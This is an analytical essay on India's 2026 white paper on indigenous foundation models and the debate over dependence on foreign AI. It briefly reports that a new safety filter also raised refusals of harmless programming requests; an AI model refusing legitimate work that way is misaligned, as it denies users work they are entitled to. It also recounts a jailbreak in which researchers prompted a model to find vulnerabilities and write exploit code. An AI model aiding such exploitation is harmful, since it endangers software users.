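# India's 2026 White Paper on Indigenous Foundation Models

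## What the white paper is and what it says

*Advancing Indigenous Foundation Models* is a white paper that the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India published in March 2026. It covers foundation models, the large AI systems that underlie chatbots, translation services and many other applications. It argues that India should develop such models itself instead of relying only on models from abroad. It also describes how India is doing this: which companies and universities have public support, where they get chips and data, which laws apply to their work and how researchers test models in Indian languages. The text is seventeen pages long, followed by references, an annex and a list of abbreviations.

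### The office and its series

The government set up the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser in November 1999 to advise the Prime Minister and the cabinet on science and technology, and the office has been under the Cabinet Secretariat since August 2018, according to its *About Office of PSA*. Ajay Kumar Sood heads it as Principal Scientific Adviser. The holder of that post also chairs the Prime Minister's Science, Technology and Innovation Advisory Council, according to India Science and Technology's government page *Office of Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA)*.

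The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) has the money and the rule-making role. It drafts the rules for online platforms, it issued the India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, and its IndiaAI division implements India's main AI programme, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. Much of the white paper therefore describes the ministry's work, though a different office published it. The two bodies' roles overlap a little on coordination. In January 2026 Public TV reported that an earlier paper from that office described an AI Governance Group, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, that would bring ministries and regulators together.

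Animesh Jain, a senior policy fellow in the office, and Kunal Thakur, a policy analyst there, wrote the white paper. They thank four people by name for advice and review. Preeti Banzal is an adviser in the same office. The other three come from organisations whose products are described in the paper: Ankush Sabharwal founded CoRover, the company behind the BharatGPT models; Sunita Sarawagi is a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, which leads the BharatGen group of models; and Mayank Singh is at IIT Gandhinagar, the source of several of the datasets and benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) listed in the paper. Model builders are an obvious group to consult, and the acknowledgement is open about who they are. But Jain and Thakur link mostly to the developers' own pages for individual models and report no outside test of any of them, so their descriptions of what the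 models do are best read as the developers' own.

The white paper came out in mid-March. *India eyes foundation model of AI that supports national requirements*, a 15 March report in The Tribune from the news agency ANI, put the release in that week. The reference list includes an item accessed on 6 March, so work on the paper was still under way only days before its release.

The white paper is the third in a series called "Emerging Policy Priorities for India's AI Ecosystem". As of late July 2026, the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed no fourth. The first, on computing, data and models as shared resources, came out at the end of December 2025, and Lokmat Times' *Govt releases white paper on democratising access to AI infrastructure* (2025) covered it the same day. The second followed on 23 January 2026, according to the date on a notice from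 the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser. It concerns what the office calls a techno-legal approach, in which developers build legal and technical safeguards into an AI system from the start, according to IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*.

The most important background to the March paper is the December one, Jain's *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (2025). Jain began by noting that India hosts nearly 20% of the world's data but only 3% of its data centre capacity, and that a handful of global firms and large cities hold most of what a developer needs. He proposed treating the building blocks of AI as public utilities, through open data repositories, subsidised computing and open collections of models. These would be modelled on India's digital public infrastructure, the shared systems with common standards that the country already runs for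 its whole population. Jain also observed that computing capacity determines whether India can train large models at home or has to rent from foreign cloud companies. The March paper builds on this work by addressing what Indian developers should build with the shared infrastructure.

### Models, training and chips

Jain and Thakur follow MeitY's governance guidelines in defining a foundation model as a large AI model, trained on massive amounts of text, images, video or audio, that people can use for many tasks, with or without further training. A bank, a hospital and a school can all adapt one multilingual model, whereas earlier methods required each to train its own from scratch. Some foundation models serve many fields, while others, such as a diagnostic model for medicine, serve one sector. Models that handle only text are called unimodal, and those that also handle images, audio or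 video are called multimodal.

Training usually has two stages. The first, pretraining, is far more expensive. Developers collect an enormous body of data, most of it not labelled with correct answers. For a language model, they split the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model receives a sequence of tokens and computes the probability of each possible next token. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. After billions or trillions of these steps, the parameters hold general patterns of language and a good deal of factual knowledge. In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset, such as questions and answers about crop disease, until it does that particular job well.

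The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. Param-1, a text model from BharatGen, has 2.9 billion and counts as a small language model (SLM), a class that runs up to a few billion parameters. Sarvam-105B, from the company Sarvam AI, has 105 billion and counts as a large language model (LLM). (Jain and Thakur at one point spell out SLM as "supervised learning models", evidently a slip.) In a common format each parameter takes two bytes of memory, so Param-1 needs about 6 gigabytes just to load and Sarvam-105B about 210. A good laptop can load Param-1, but Sarvam-105B normally has to be spread over several graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Pretraining a large model can occupy hundreds or thousands of GPUs for weeks, which is why so much of Indian AI policy concerns access to them.

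### The IndiaAI Mission

Most of the activity described in the white paper belongs to one programme, the IndiaAI Mission. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees) over five years. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* divides the programme into seven components: computing capacity, a centre for developing Indian models, a platform for datasets, applications for public needs, training and education, finance for startups, and safe and trusted AI. In January 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, spoke of a second edition with more money (Athrady, *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding*). Ten months later Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) still gave the mission's size as ₹10,372 crore.

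### What the paper contains

In the two-page introduction, Jain and Thakur argue for Indian models. Anything built on a foundation model inherits the effects of its design and training, including biases and gaps. They conclude that relying solely on foreign models leaves Indian languages and culture under-represented and limits the country's control. They also argue for small models alongside large ones. Developers would use a large model as a base and derive cheaper, specialised models from it for farming, health, education and small businesses.

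The next five pages cover model building, beginning with the mission's competition for developers, which selected twelve teams in two rounds during 2025, and then models that Indian companies showed at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Some of this work happened outside the competition. The software company Zoho, for example, built its own language models for business customers. Jain and Thakur then turn to computing, which accounts for about 44% of the mission's budget. The mission rents out GPUs at a subsidised price through an online portal. MeitY also sets conditions for private cloud companies that want government business, including rules on where data is stored and how a customer can leave. The pages on data introduce AIKosh, the mission's public repository of datasets and models, which developers can use to train and test models.

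Governance takes up nine of the white paper's seventeen pages. India has no single AI statute, so Jain and Thakur describe several instruments that apply at different stages of a model's life. MeitY's guidelines, which are not law, recommend dividing responsibility in proportion to each party's role and the risk involved. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 applies wherever a developer processes personal data, including during training. Platform rules cover the services through which people use a model, and a proposed amendment to them deals with labelling AI-generated content. On copyright, the paper describes a government committee's proposal for a blanket licence, under which developers could train on any lawfully accessed work and would owe royalties once they commercialise the result. At several points, the paper sets India's position beside those of the European Union,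 China and Singapore. The copyright discussion comes closest to weighing one policy against another, since it includes the alternatives the committee rejected and some of its reasons.

The last and longest part of the governance chapter catalogues Indian benchmarks. They cover areas that global tests tend to miss, including knowledge of regional history and law, speech in Indian accents, sentences that mix Hindi and English, and stereotypes about Indian social groups. The white paper also gives an administrative reason for having such benchmarks: a government department that wants to buy a model needs a standard way to compare the candidates.

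A one-page conclusion places India in a wider movement of states that treat foundation models as a sovereign capability, resting on chips, data centres and data as much as on the models themselves. It closes with three ambitions for the country:

- to reduce its structural dependence on external providers;
- to make adoption inclusive and affordable across Indian languages, regions and sectors, through a mix of large, multimodal and small models;
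- to become a credible contributor to global innovation.

The annex is a table of the twelve selected developers, with the type of model each is working on and usually its size. The entries range from general language models to a system that would read brain signals for early signs of neurological disease. Many of the models are still in development or have only been proposed.

### An explanatory brief or a roadmap

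News agencies presented all this as a government plan. New Kerala's *India's AI Push*, a report from the agency IANS, uses the word "roadmap" in its headline and first sentence, and later refers to a strategy. The ANI report in The Tribune includes a passage on India's objectives that comes almost word for word from Jain and Thakur, but attributes it to "the government".

The office claims much less for the paper than the two news reports do. Every paper in the series opens with the same notice, which calls the papers "explanatory briefs" meant to stimulate discussion and says their views "should not be construed as formal policy positions". The paper is therefore not formal policy, but neither news report mentions the notice. The agencies did take the word "roadmap" from the paper, where Jain and Thakur write twice of "India's roadmap", meaning the range of projects already under way. They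 also state national objectives in the confident present tense of an official plan, so a journalist on a deadline could easily mistake the paper for one.

The contents are consistent with the notice. Unlike a roadmap, the white paper gives no years for future developments. It says the twelve teams' models are expected to appear on AIKosh, for example, but not when. The dates it attaches to results are in the past: the 2025 selections, a count of GPUs from December 2025 and a count of datasets from February 2026. A rough schedule for some of the teams became public only in November, when an official told Business Standard that five of the selected developers, Gnani, Gan AI, Fractal, Tech Mahindra and Shodh AI, were working to release models over the next 12 to 15 months.

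The white paper includes no new money. Both of its budget figures, the total and the share for computing, belong to the existing mission. Jain and Thakur also don't assign anyone a task. They write that finding good uses for AI and developing benchmarks for each of them "should also be given importance", but they don't say which ministry or agency should do it, or by when.

The paper gives no measure of success, which is its most serious gap for anyone who wants to judge in 2030 whether India has succeeded. Jain and Thakur say that regulators need benchmarks to set thresholds for acceptable performance, but they propose no threshold and report no model's score. The first of their three ambitions is to reduce India's dependence, but they don't estimate how dependent the country is now, whether by share of users, spending or government systems, or say how far that dependence should fall.

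The white paper is an explanatory brief, not evidence of what the government has promised. Those commitments are found in the 2024 cabinet decision, the statutes and MeitY's rules. The cabinet decision, for example, specified a sum, an implementing body and a target of at least 10,000 GPUs, so the Press Information Bureau could later report 38,000 against that target. An explanatory brief doesn't need to include such commitments, and the white paper fulfills its purpose by the standard of its series.

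Policy may nonetheless be moving in the paper's direction. In November 2026, unnamed senior officials told Business Standard that the central government would probably push for Indian models in state-run critical sectors such as defence and aerospace. One said this could include asking critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely, which would turn the first of the paper's three ambitions, less dependence on outside providers, into an instruction to those departments. The newspaper did not report any order or connect the idea with the white paper.

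## Why the paper treats dependence on foreign models as a problem

Jain and Thakur make the case for Indian models in little more than a page, split between the introduction and the opening of the chapter on model building. They don't separate the steps. In order, the argument runs:

1. Developers adapt one foundation model to many uses, so decisions about its design and training affect all of those uses.
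2. Many of the foundation models in wide use in India come from abroad, and their training data don't adequately reflect Indian languages and cultures.
3. Any bias in such a model passes to every application that depends on it.
4. As long as India depends on models from abroad, it has less power to make AI transparent and inclusive and to keep it in line with the country's own priorities.
5. India should therefore build its own foundation models, with more diverse data and under its own rules.

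Jain and Thakur cite a 2021 report from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models for the first premise. The second and fourth premises, which make the claims about India, have no reference. Both are plausible, but they give no figure for how badly foreign models serve speakers of Odia, for instance, and no example of a ministry that asked a foreign developer for information and failed to get it.

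The white paper also doesn't distinguish between three harms that call for different remedies. The first is poor fit, where a model answers badly in Tamil or gets Indian law and custom wrong. The second is lack of control, where Indian authorities can't inspect how a developer made its model or require changes, even if the model works well. The third is loss of supply, where the owner or a foreign government withdraws a model that works well and raises no objection.

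Premises 2 and 3 are about poor fit, and premise 4 is about control. Jain and Thakur barely discuss loss of supply. They mention in their conclusion that some countries have put stricter controls on advanced chips, but they never describe a government cutting off access to a model, which the United States did three months after they published.

### Poor fit and the open-weight alternative

Premise 1 is sound, but it applies equally to Indian and foreign models. A flaw in a popular Indian model would also reach every bank and clinic that had built on it. Using several base models reduces that risk, wherever they come from.

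The second premise, that foreign models work poorly in Indian languages, is probably less true than it was. Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of Sarvam AI, would benefit commercially if foreign models were weak, yet he acknowledged in November 2026 that models had become better in Indian languages, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). He still thinks most AI puts English first. The white paper contains no test results that would show how large the remaining gap is.

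Even where the gap is large, a developer can often narrow it without training a model from scratch. Some companies publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An Indian team can continue pretraining such a model on Indian text, fine-tune it on examples of the task and run it on its own machines. This avoids the most expensive stage of training. How much general ability the team gives up depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

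Jain and Thakur don't weigh this option, but Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the school of data science and AI at IIT Madras, and Krishnan Narayanan of the research organisation itihaasa do. Their column *AI models for India*, written soon after the IndiaAI Mission's call for proposals of January 2025, described small, specialised models as the country's immediate opportunity. They accepted that the first stage of training might rely on larger global models. They argued that fine-tuning for a narrow task makes it easier to control what a model does, though small models reason less well than large ones.

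The same column contains a better technical argument for pretraining at home than any in the white paper. Before pretraining, a developer has to decide how to split text into tokens. English words mostly keep their form, so a simple method works. In Tamil, the word for "book" changes with its grammatical case, so a token that captures only "book" loses part of the meaning. In Hindi, a verb phrase of several words can carry a single tense, and a bad split may obscure it. Ravindran and Narayanan conclude that Indian languages need their own rules for tokenisation, which could also greatly reduce the cost of training and running a model. A team that adapts a foreign model inherits its tokeniser. It can add new tokens, but they become useful only after the model is trained on a lot more text. Adaptation can therefore fix some of the poor fit cheaply, but the part caused by tokenisation is more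 expensive to fix.

Defenders of Indian models also reply that a company that publishes its parameters today may attach stricter licence terms to its next model, or stop publishing. Copies that Indian users have already downloaded would keep working, normally under the old terms. But at the current pace of development, a model that is close to the frontier when a team downloads it could be far behind a year later.

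The other reply is that open-weight developers usually publish a model's parameters but not its training data. An Indian user can test what the model does but can't trace a bias to its source or check whether the developer left out most of the available Marathi text. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) includes foreign pretrained models among the "upstream dependencies" that remain even when a country keeps all its data at home, because such models can shape how the finished system behaves.

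Hidden data matters more when the developer answers to a government with strong views. In *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (Business Standard, 2026), the columnist Nitin Desai reports that a Chinese model refused to answer a question about the events at Tiananmen in 1989. He also describes an exercise in which another Chinese model gave balanced answers to political questions in English but pro-Chinese answers to questions in Chinese. Several models from the United States, France and China seemed to reflect the outlook of their home governments. An Indian team could remove some of this bias by fine-tuning, but it would have to find the bias first, and the Chinese example suggests that testing only in English would miss much of it.

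The poor fit of foreign models by itself justifies spending on Indian text, speech and tests, which also improve adapted foreign models, but it gives only limited support for pretraining large models from scratch.

Premise 3 also needs a qualification, because Indian data would bring in the prejudices of Indian society along with knowledge that foreign datasets lack. Jain and Thakur expect models trained on "more diverse data" to be less biased. They also describe a benchmark that tests for stereotypes about 85 Indian identity groups, which is as necessary for an Indian model as for an American one.

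### What control would consist of

Premise 4 contains two separate claims, one about transparency and one about national priorities.

Indian ministries and courts have much more power over a company in Bengaluru than over one with its staff and servers in California. They can order the Bengaluru company to produce documents or alter a product, and penalise it if it refuses. An Indian company can still be as secretive about its training data as an American one.

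India still has some power over foreign companies, though, because they want to sell there. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. The European Union already uses this kind of power. As Jain and Thakur explain, its AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to share information with the firms that build on them. India could try something similar. Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026), of the Strategic Foresight Group in Mumbai, recommend that India use its market to negotiate compliance from global providers. They would also require a national security impact report for every model, whether made in India or imported.

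Regulation could provide much of the transparency that Jain and Thakur want for far less than it costs to train a model. It fails when the foreign company would rather leave the market than comply, or when its own government gives it a conflicting order.

"Alignment with national priorities" is harder to assess, since Jain and Thakur don't define the priorities or name who would set them. Some cases are simple, such as Ravindran and Narayanan's example that AI systems in India have to respect the country's official boundaries. A developer can teach that to a foreign model or an Indian one. More broadly, Jain and Thakur want foundation models governed in line with India's values, laws and security interests. Desai also wants India to promote domestic models, but ones relatively free of control by their owners and the government. These aims can conflict, since a model that followed the Indian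 government's line on a contested question would have the same kind of defect that Desai found in the Chinese models.

### The American directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to find and repair weaknesses in software.

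Three days later, the US government issued an export control directive ordering the company to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It cited national security but gave no details. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Earlier US controls on AI had applied to chips and other hardware. This was the first to target specific AI models, according to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*.

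The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, writes that customers worldwide share the same cloud system, so enforcing a nationality rule on some of them was impractical. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available.

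The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Stanciuc connects the order with a jailbreak that a well-known figure had published on X on 10 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) instead traces the order to a report in which researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the demonstration code. The company complied with the order but objected publicly that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users.

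On 26 June the US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, nearly nineteen days after the shutdown. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases but also causes more refusals of harmless programming requests. The company also promised the US government expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it and the government were still discussing when the foreign organisations in the Mythos programme would regain access.

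### How India responded

The Hindu BusinessLine's *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026), published the day after the order, reported no direct impact in India so far, though the experts it consulted called the episode a wake-up call for Indian organisations. The models had been on sale for three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on them.

The political reaction was much stronger. Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament from the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party, said that for a country in India's position there was "no alternative to building sovereign AI capability", according to Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026). Stan recorded a proposal for a fund of ₹500 billion a year. That is nearly five times the total the cabinet approved for the five-year IndiaAI Mission, or about 24 times the mission's average annual funding. Others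 in the same debate called for India to take the cheaper course of using open-source and Chinese models.

The government asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy and recommend how to close them, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. The think tank's proposals could lead to a larger IndiaAI Mission or a new programme. The details are uncertain because Kumar took them from The Economic Times, which relied on a single unnamed source.

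India also pursued the matter through diplomacy. S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in MeitY, raised it in Washington on 25 June at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to build AI supply chains that exclude China. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he told the news agency ANI (*India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026). He said US officials had explained how they would ensure that access was not an issue "for trusted partners". He was more definite in an interview with Seth (*US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, 2026), describing an assurance that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off".

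The assurance has some value, since breaking it would embarrass the US government with a country it is courting. But neither report mentions a written text, and the wording leaves two large gaps. First, a promise about technology India already has doesn't cover models that the United States declines to release abroad, and Krishnan said that US officials were considering a review of models before release. Second, the United States decides who counts as a trusted partner, and in June it made no exception for any country.

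### What the cutoff does and doesn't prove

The June case shows that the risk of losing supply is real. A foreign government cut off access to a commercial model within hours, without notice, and for a reason unrelated to India. A good relationship with the supplier would not have helped, because Anthropic obeyed the order despite opposing it. A contract would not have helped either, because no American company can promise an Indian customer that it will defy the Commerce Department.

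India's exposure to such orders is also growing. Tata Consultancy Services, one of the country's largest companies, has agreed to provide Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 of its employees and to build products on it for clients in finance, health care and the public sector. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models and had come a year after such products went into use, the effect would have been much greater than three days of lost experiments.

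The case is weaker as an argument for replacing foreign models altogether. It involved two models from one company for less than three weeks. Indian users could switch to Anthropic's older models or to competitors' models, and an open-weight model on an Indian server would have kept working. An organisation that had already tested a second model and prepared to switch would have lost little beyond some quality. Such preparation is a much cheaper way to protect against a single supplier's failure than a national model programme. It doesn't protect against an order that covers every American supplier at once. India would then need models it already holds, whether Indian or downloaded.

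The shutdown made an Indian substitute more valuable but no easier to build. In June, Indian developers could not offer a replacement for Fable 5. Their largest released model, Sarvam-105B, is much smaller than frontier models, and they train on imported chips, which the United States also controls. A weaker model is often good enough to summarise hospital records or answer questions about pensions, but not for a team that uses the strongest available model to find holes in its network defences. The argument for an Indian substitute therefore has to be made service by service, which the white paper never does.

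### The case for applications first

Some opponents of the white paper's priorities share its concern for Indian users but would spend the money on services for them instead. Waslekar and colleagues, who criticise this view, describe it as an ambition to make India the "use case capital" of the world, with Indian firms building services for farming, health and education on whatever base models are available.

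The first argument for relying on foreign models is financial. Waslekar and colleagues estimate that public and private sources in India could together provide about $20 billion for AI and related technologies over the next few years, while China may invest $350 billion and the United States about $1 trillion. A country outspent fifty to one will probably remain behind in general-purpose models, and each model it finishes will soon be out of date. Applications avoid this problem because a crop advice service, for example, improves whenever its operator switches to a better foreign model, and the foreign developer pays for the improvement.

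Nandan Nilekani, the architect of the Aadhaar identity system and chairman of the software company Infosys, regards voice as the only practical interface for digital equality, according to Business Standard. Hundreds of millions of Indians still use basic phones. The obstacle for them is often the lack of a reliable service they can speak to in their own language, and a stronger base model removes only part of that obstacle.

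Waslekar and colleagues reply that a strategy centred on applications puts national sovereignty at risk by leaving India dependent on foreign infrastructure and algorithms. They wrote this in January 2026, and the June order later provided a concrete example. But their argument only partly supports Jain and Thakur's, because they consider India's concentration on language models in local languages a distraction. They want the country to pursue AI for scientific discovery, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Two of the twelve teams in the IndiaAI Mission, Shodh AI and Zenteiq, are working on scientific models, but most of the others are building the language and speech systems that Waslekar and colleagues consider secondary.

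Ravindran and Narayanan take a position between the two camps. They want Indian foundation models for critical areas, such as national security, health care and governance, and global models for less sensitive ones. They approve of the quick results that the mission asked for and treat them as first steps. For the long term, they would fund research on better model architectures, more efficient training, and methods that need less data from each field. Part of their reasoning is outdated, because they wrote in early 2025 that even the newest models struggled with novel questions, which is no longer true of the best ones. The case for research on efficient training doesn't depend on that claim, since a country with less computing power than its rivals gains more than they do from every method that reduces the computing needed.

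Applications and base models compete for money only to a limited extent. Jain and Thakur also want small, specialised models built on top of large ones. The dispute is over whether the large model has to be Indian. It usually does not for a service that can change its base model in a week.

### Managed interdependence

Singh and Sengupta, who both work for the consulting company Accenture and wrote in a personal capacity, reject the choice between independence and dependence. They treat sovereignty in AI as a matter of degree and try to calculate how much foreign involvement a country should accept. In their model a planner chooses spending and a level of openness, *O*, which runs from 0 (complete isolation) to 1 (full participation in global networks), so as to maximise

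W = αS + (1 − α)G(O) − λP(O).

Here *S* is an index of national capability in data, computing, models and norms. *G* is the benefit of openness, *P* is the exposure that comes with it, α is the weight that the planner puts on sovereignty, and λ is the planner's sensitivity to risk. Singh and Sengupta assume that the benefits flatten out as openness increases, G(O) = g ln(1 + kO), while exposure rises in a straight line, P(O) = pO. The planner should open up until the next bit of benefit equals the next bit of risk, that is, until (1 − α)gk/(1 + kO) = λp. Solving for *O* gives

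O* = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k,

with 0 and 1 as the limits.

Suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.7, g = 1 and k = 10. If the loss from exposure, λp, is 0.5, the best level of openness is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If an event like the June shutdown leads the planner to raise the estimate of λp by half, to 0.75, the best level falls to 0.3. It reaches zero only when λp rises to 3, six times the original figure. On these assumptions, such a shutdown is a reason to depend less on foreign suppliers, but only a far greater shock would justify ceasing to use them altogether.

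Singh and Sengupta's model favors a policy between isolation and complete openness only for a middle range of values, and they don't estimate *g*, *k*, *p* or λ for India. Their value for α, about 0.7, is a supposition. The model therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that isolation and complete openness are rarely the best policy. It is useful mainly because using it to argue for more independence means stating what the country would give up, which Jain and Thakur leave out.

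Singh and Sengupta's practical advice is more persuasive than their algebra. They would keep importing chips and tools and taking part in open-source projects and foreign research, but would require models for sensitive public services to run on machines in India. They want exit terms in contracts with foreign suppliers and a domestic fallback for critical work. They prefer fine-tuned models for health, farming and welfare programmes to a single frontier model. A fallback would have worked in June, but an exit clause would have done nothing, because it lets a customer leave a supplier and can't keep the supplier's model running.

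They also point out that a model can start out Indian and become less so through updates and connections to outside services. A ministry that can't tell when its model's behavior has changed has little control over it, no matter who trained it. They think India risks paying for the inputs of sovereignty, such as chips and new models, without building the capacity to monitor and maintain what it already has.

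### The warning about a digital colony

Raghavan also argues that India's use of foreign models benefits the companies that own them. At the Bengaluru Tech Summit on 17 November 2026, he said that Indians who take pride in their country's heavy use of ChatGPT are mistaken. When Indians question a foreign system, he argued, their data leaves the country, and the foreign company uses it to improve a model that Indians then use even more. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, and compared this to the colonial trade in which India exported cotton and imported cloth. He concluded that the country could become a "digital colony".

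The comparison shows an economic problem that the white paper leaves out. Even if a foreign model works perfectly in Kannada and no government ever interrupts access to it, the profits and most of the skilled work stay abroad. This is an argument for industrial policy, and it doesn't depend on foreign models being biased or unreliable.

The paper's argument about data is less convincing. A company may train on what users type only if its terms and the law allow it, and business contracts often forbid this. India could also restrict it by law. An open-weight model running on an Indian server need not send any data abroad.

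Raghavan's company seems to see a market for that last arrangement. On the day of the speech, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that gives customers access to both Sarvam's models and global ones through a single connection. Sarvam promotes it as an Indian alternative for running models on GPUs in India. The launch suggests that Sarvam's customers want foreign models too, and that much of the protection Raghavan asks for comes from where a model runs. It doesn't refute the warning, since a company can reasonably sell foreign models while it develops better ones of its own.

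### A rule for critical departments

The November 2026 plan to ask critical departments to keep out foreign frontier models would apply the argument for independence where it is strongest. According to Business Standard, the request could go to both central and state government departments, and could cover AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, as well as models. Defence organisations are already developing language models for air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Officials have also asked them to review where they could use models from the IndiaAI Mission. One official said that the government was in constant talks with the selected developers about expanding the scope of their models, and that some of the models had reached "up to 80 per cent" of the capacity of leading foreign ones. The official did not name a test for this figure.

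For these users, control and supply matter much more than fit. A military planner can't send secrets to a server in another country, or rely in a crisis on a service that a foreign official can suspend at short notice. Ravindran and Narayanan listed national security among the areas for Indian models well before the June order.

The officials did not say whether the rule covers foreign open-weight models running on air-gapped Indian computers. Such a model sends out no data, and nobody abroad can switch it off. If the rule does cover these models, departments would give up useful systems to guard against the one remaining danger, a hidden flaw or deliberately planted behaviour that tests had failed to find. That may be justified for weapons and intelligence work, but it is harder to justify for an aerospace laboratory that wants help with routine engineering code.

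A complete ban would also disrupt its users' work more than the American order did. In June, Indian organisations lost access to two models for nearly nineteen days but kept all the others. A department under a complete ban would lose every foreign frontier model for as long as the rule lasted. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how well Indian models do that department's work, so the government would need to test them on that work before imposing the ban.

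## What counts as an indigenous model

A rule that keeps foreign models out of critical departments needs a way to tell which models are foreign, and the white paper doesn't give one. Jain and Thakur use "indigenous" throughout and call several of the same models "sovereign", but they define neither word. The "major indigenous models" they list from the AI Impact Summit include Sarvam-105B, which Sarvam AI trained from scratch, and Project Indus, which Tech Mahindra introduced with the American chip company Nvidia. They don't explain what Nvidia contributed, or how large a foreign contribution would disqualify a model.

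In its conclusion, the White Paper says India is building "indigenous capability across the foundation-model stack". If this were the standard for calling a model indigenous, it would probably exclude every model in the paper, because the stack includes chips, which Indian developers import.

### The parts of a model's origin

At least six parts of a model can be Indian or foreign, largely independently of one another:

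- **Ownership:** who owns and controls the organisation that developed the model.
- **Parameters:** whether the developer trained them from scratch, starting from random numbers, or began with another organisation's model.
- **Data:** where the training material came from and who selected it.
- **Computers:** where the machines stand and who operates them.
- **Chips:** who designed and manufactured the processors.
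- **Licence:** who may download, change and run the model, and on what terms.

Even ownership alone can be hard to classify. Avataar AI, a Bengaluru company in the IndiaAI Mission, has raised $55 million from Peak XV Partners and the American firm Tiger Global, according to The Next Web's *India’s Avataar AI launches a video model that costs $0.005 per second*. Most people would still call it an Indian company, but a formal test would need a limit on foreign ownership.

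Data is even harder to classify, because text in an Indian language may not have originated in India. Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation*, write that developers train most large language models on translations of English datasets, which come mainly from urban settings. In one of their examples, "I went to a movie yesterday with my friend", a Hindi translator has to add a detail missing from the English, because the Hindi verb shows whether the speaker is a man or a woman. A model trained on millions of such translations may learn good Hindi but little about how Hindi speakers see the world.

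### Indigenous, sovereign, open and locally hosted

The terms "indigenous", "sovereign", "open" and "locally hosted" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. "Indigenous" refers to where a model came from. A model is sovereign if India can keep using, inspecting and changing it even when a foreign company or government objects. An open model is usually an open-weight one, though developers often call it "open-source". A locally hosted model runs on computers in India.

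The owner of a closed American model can switch it off even if it is hosted in a Mumbai data centre. A French developer can't switch off an open-weight model running on a ministry's own server, but that model isn't indigenous. If an Indian company builds a model from scratch and offers it only through its own servers, the model is indigenous, but customers depend on the company for access.

Singh and Sengupta make a similar distinction for data. Data localisation means that the law requires companies to store data in the country, though foreign firms may still manage it. Data sovereignty means that the country also controls the technology that stores and processes the data. For "true AI sovereignty" they would add ownership of data centres and chip factories, among other things. No country meets that standard fully. The capability index *S* in their planner's formula is a weighted sum:

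S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N.

*D*, *C*, *M* and *N* are a country's capacities in data, computing, models and norms, each between 0 and 1. The weights *w* add up to 1 and show how much the government values each capacity.

A sum like this can hide a serious weakness. With equal weights, a country that scores 1 on data, models and norms but 0 on computing gets 0.75, although it couldn't train another model by itself. Singh and Sengupta partly allow for this by making *M* depend on direct spending and on the product of data and computing, which is zero if either is missing. But enough direct spending can still bring *M* close to 1. The separate scores are more useful than the total to a ministry choosing a model.

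### Three tiers of Indian model

The most developed definition so far comes from Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*. Avinash Agarwal is a government official, a deputy director general at the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs the Aadhaar identity system. Vridhi Jain, who is not the Jain of the white paper, was an intern there. They offer a working definition for comparing models and deciding on funding, not an official rule. It has three tiers:

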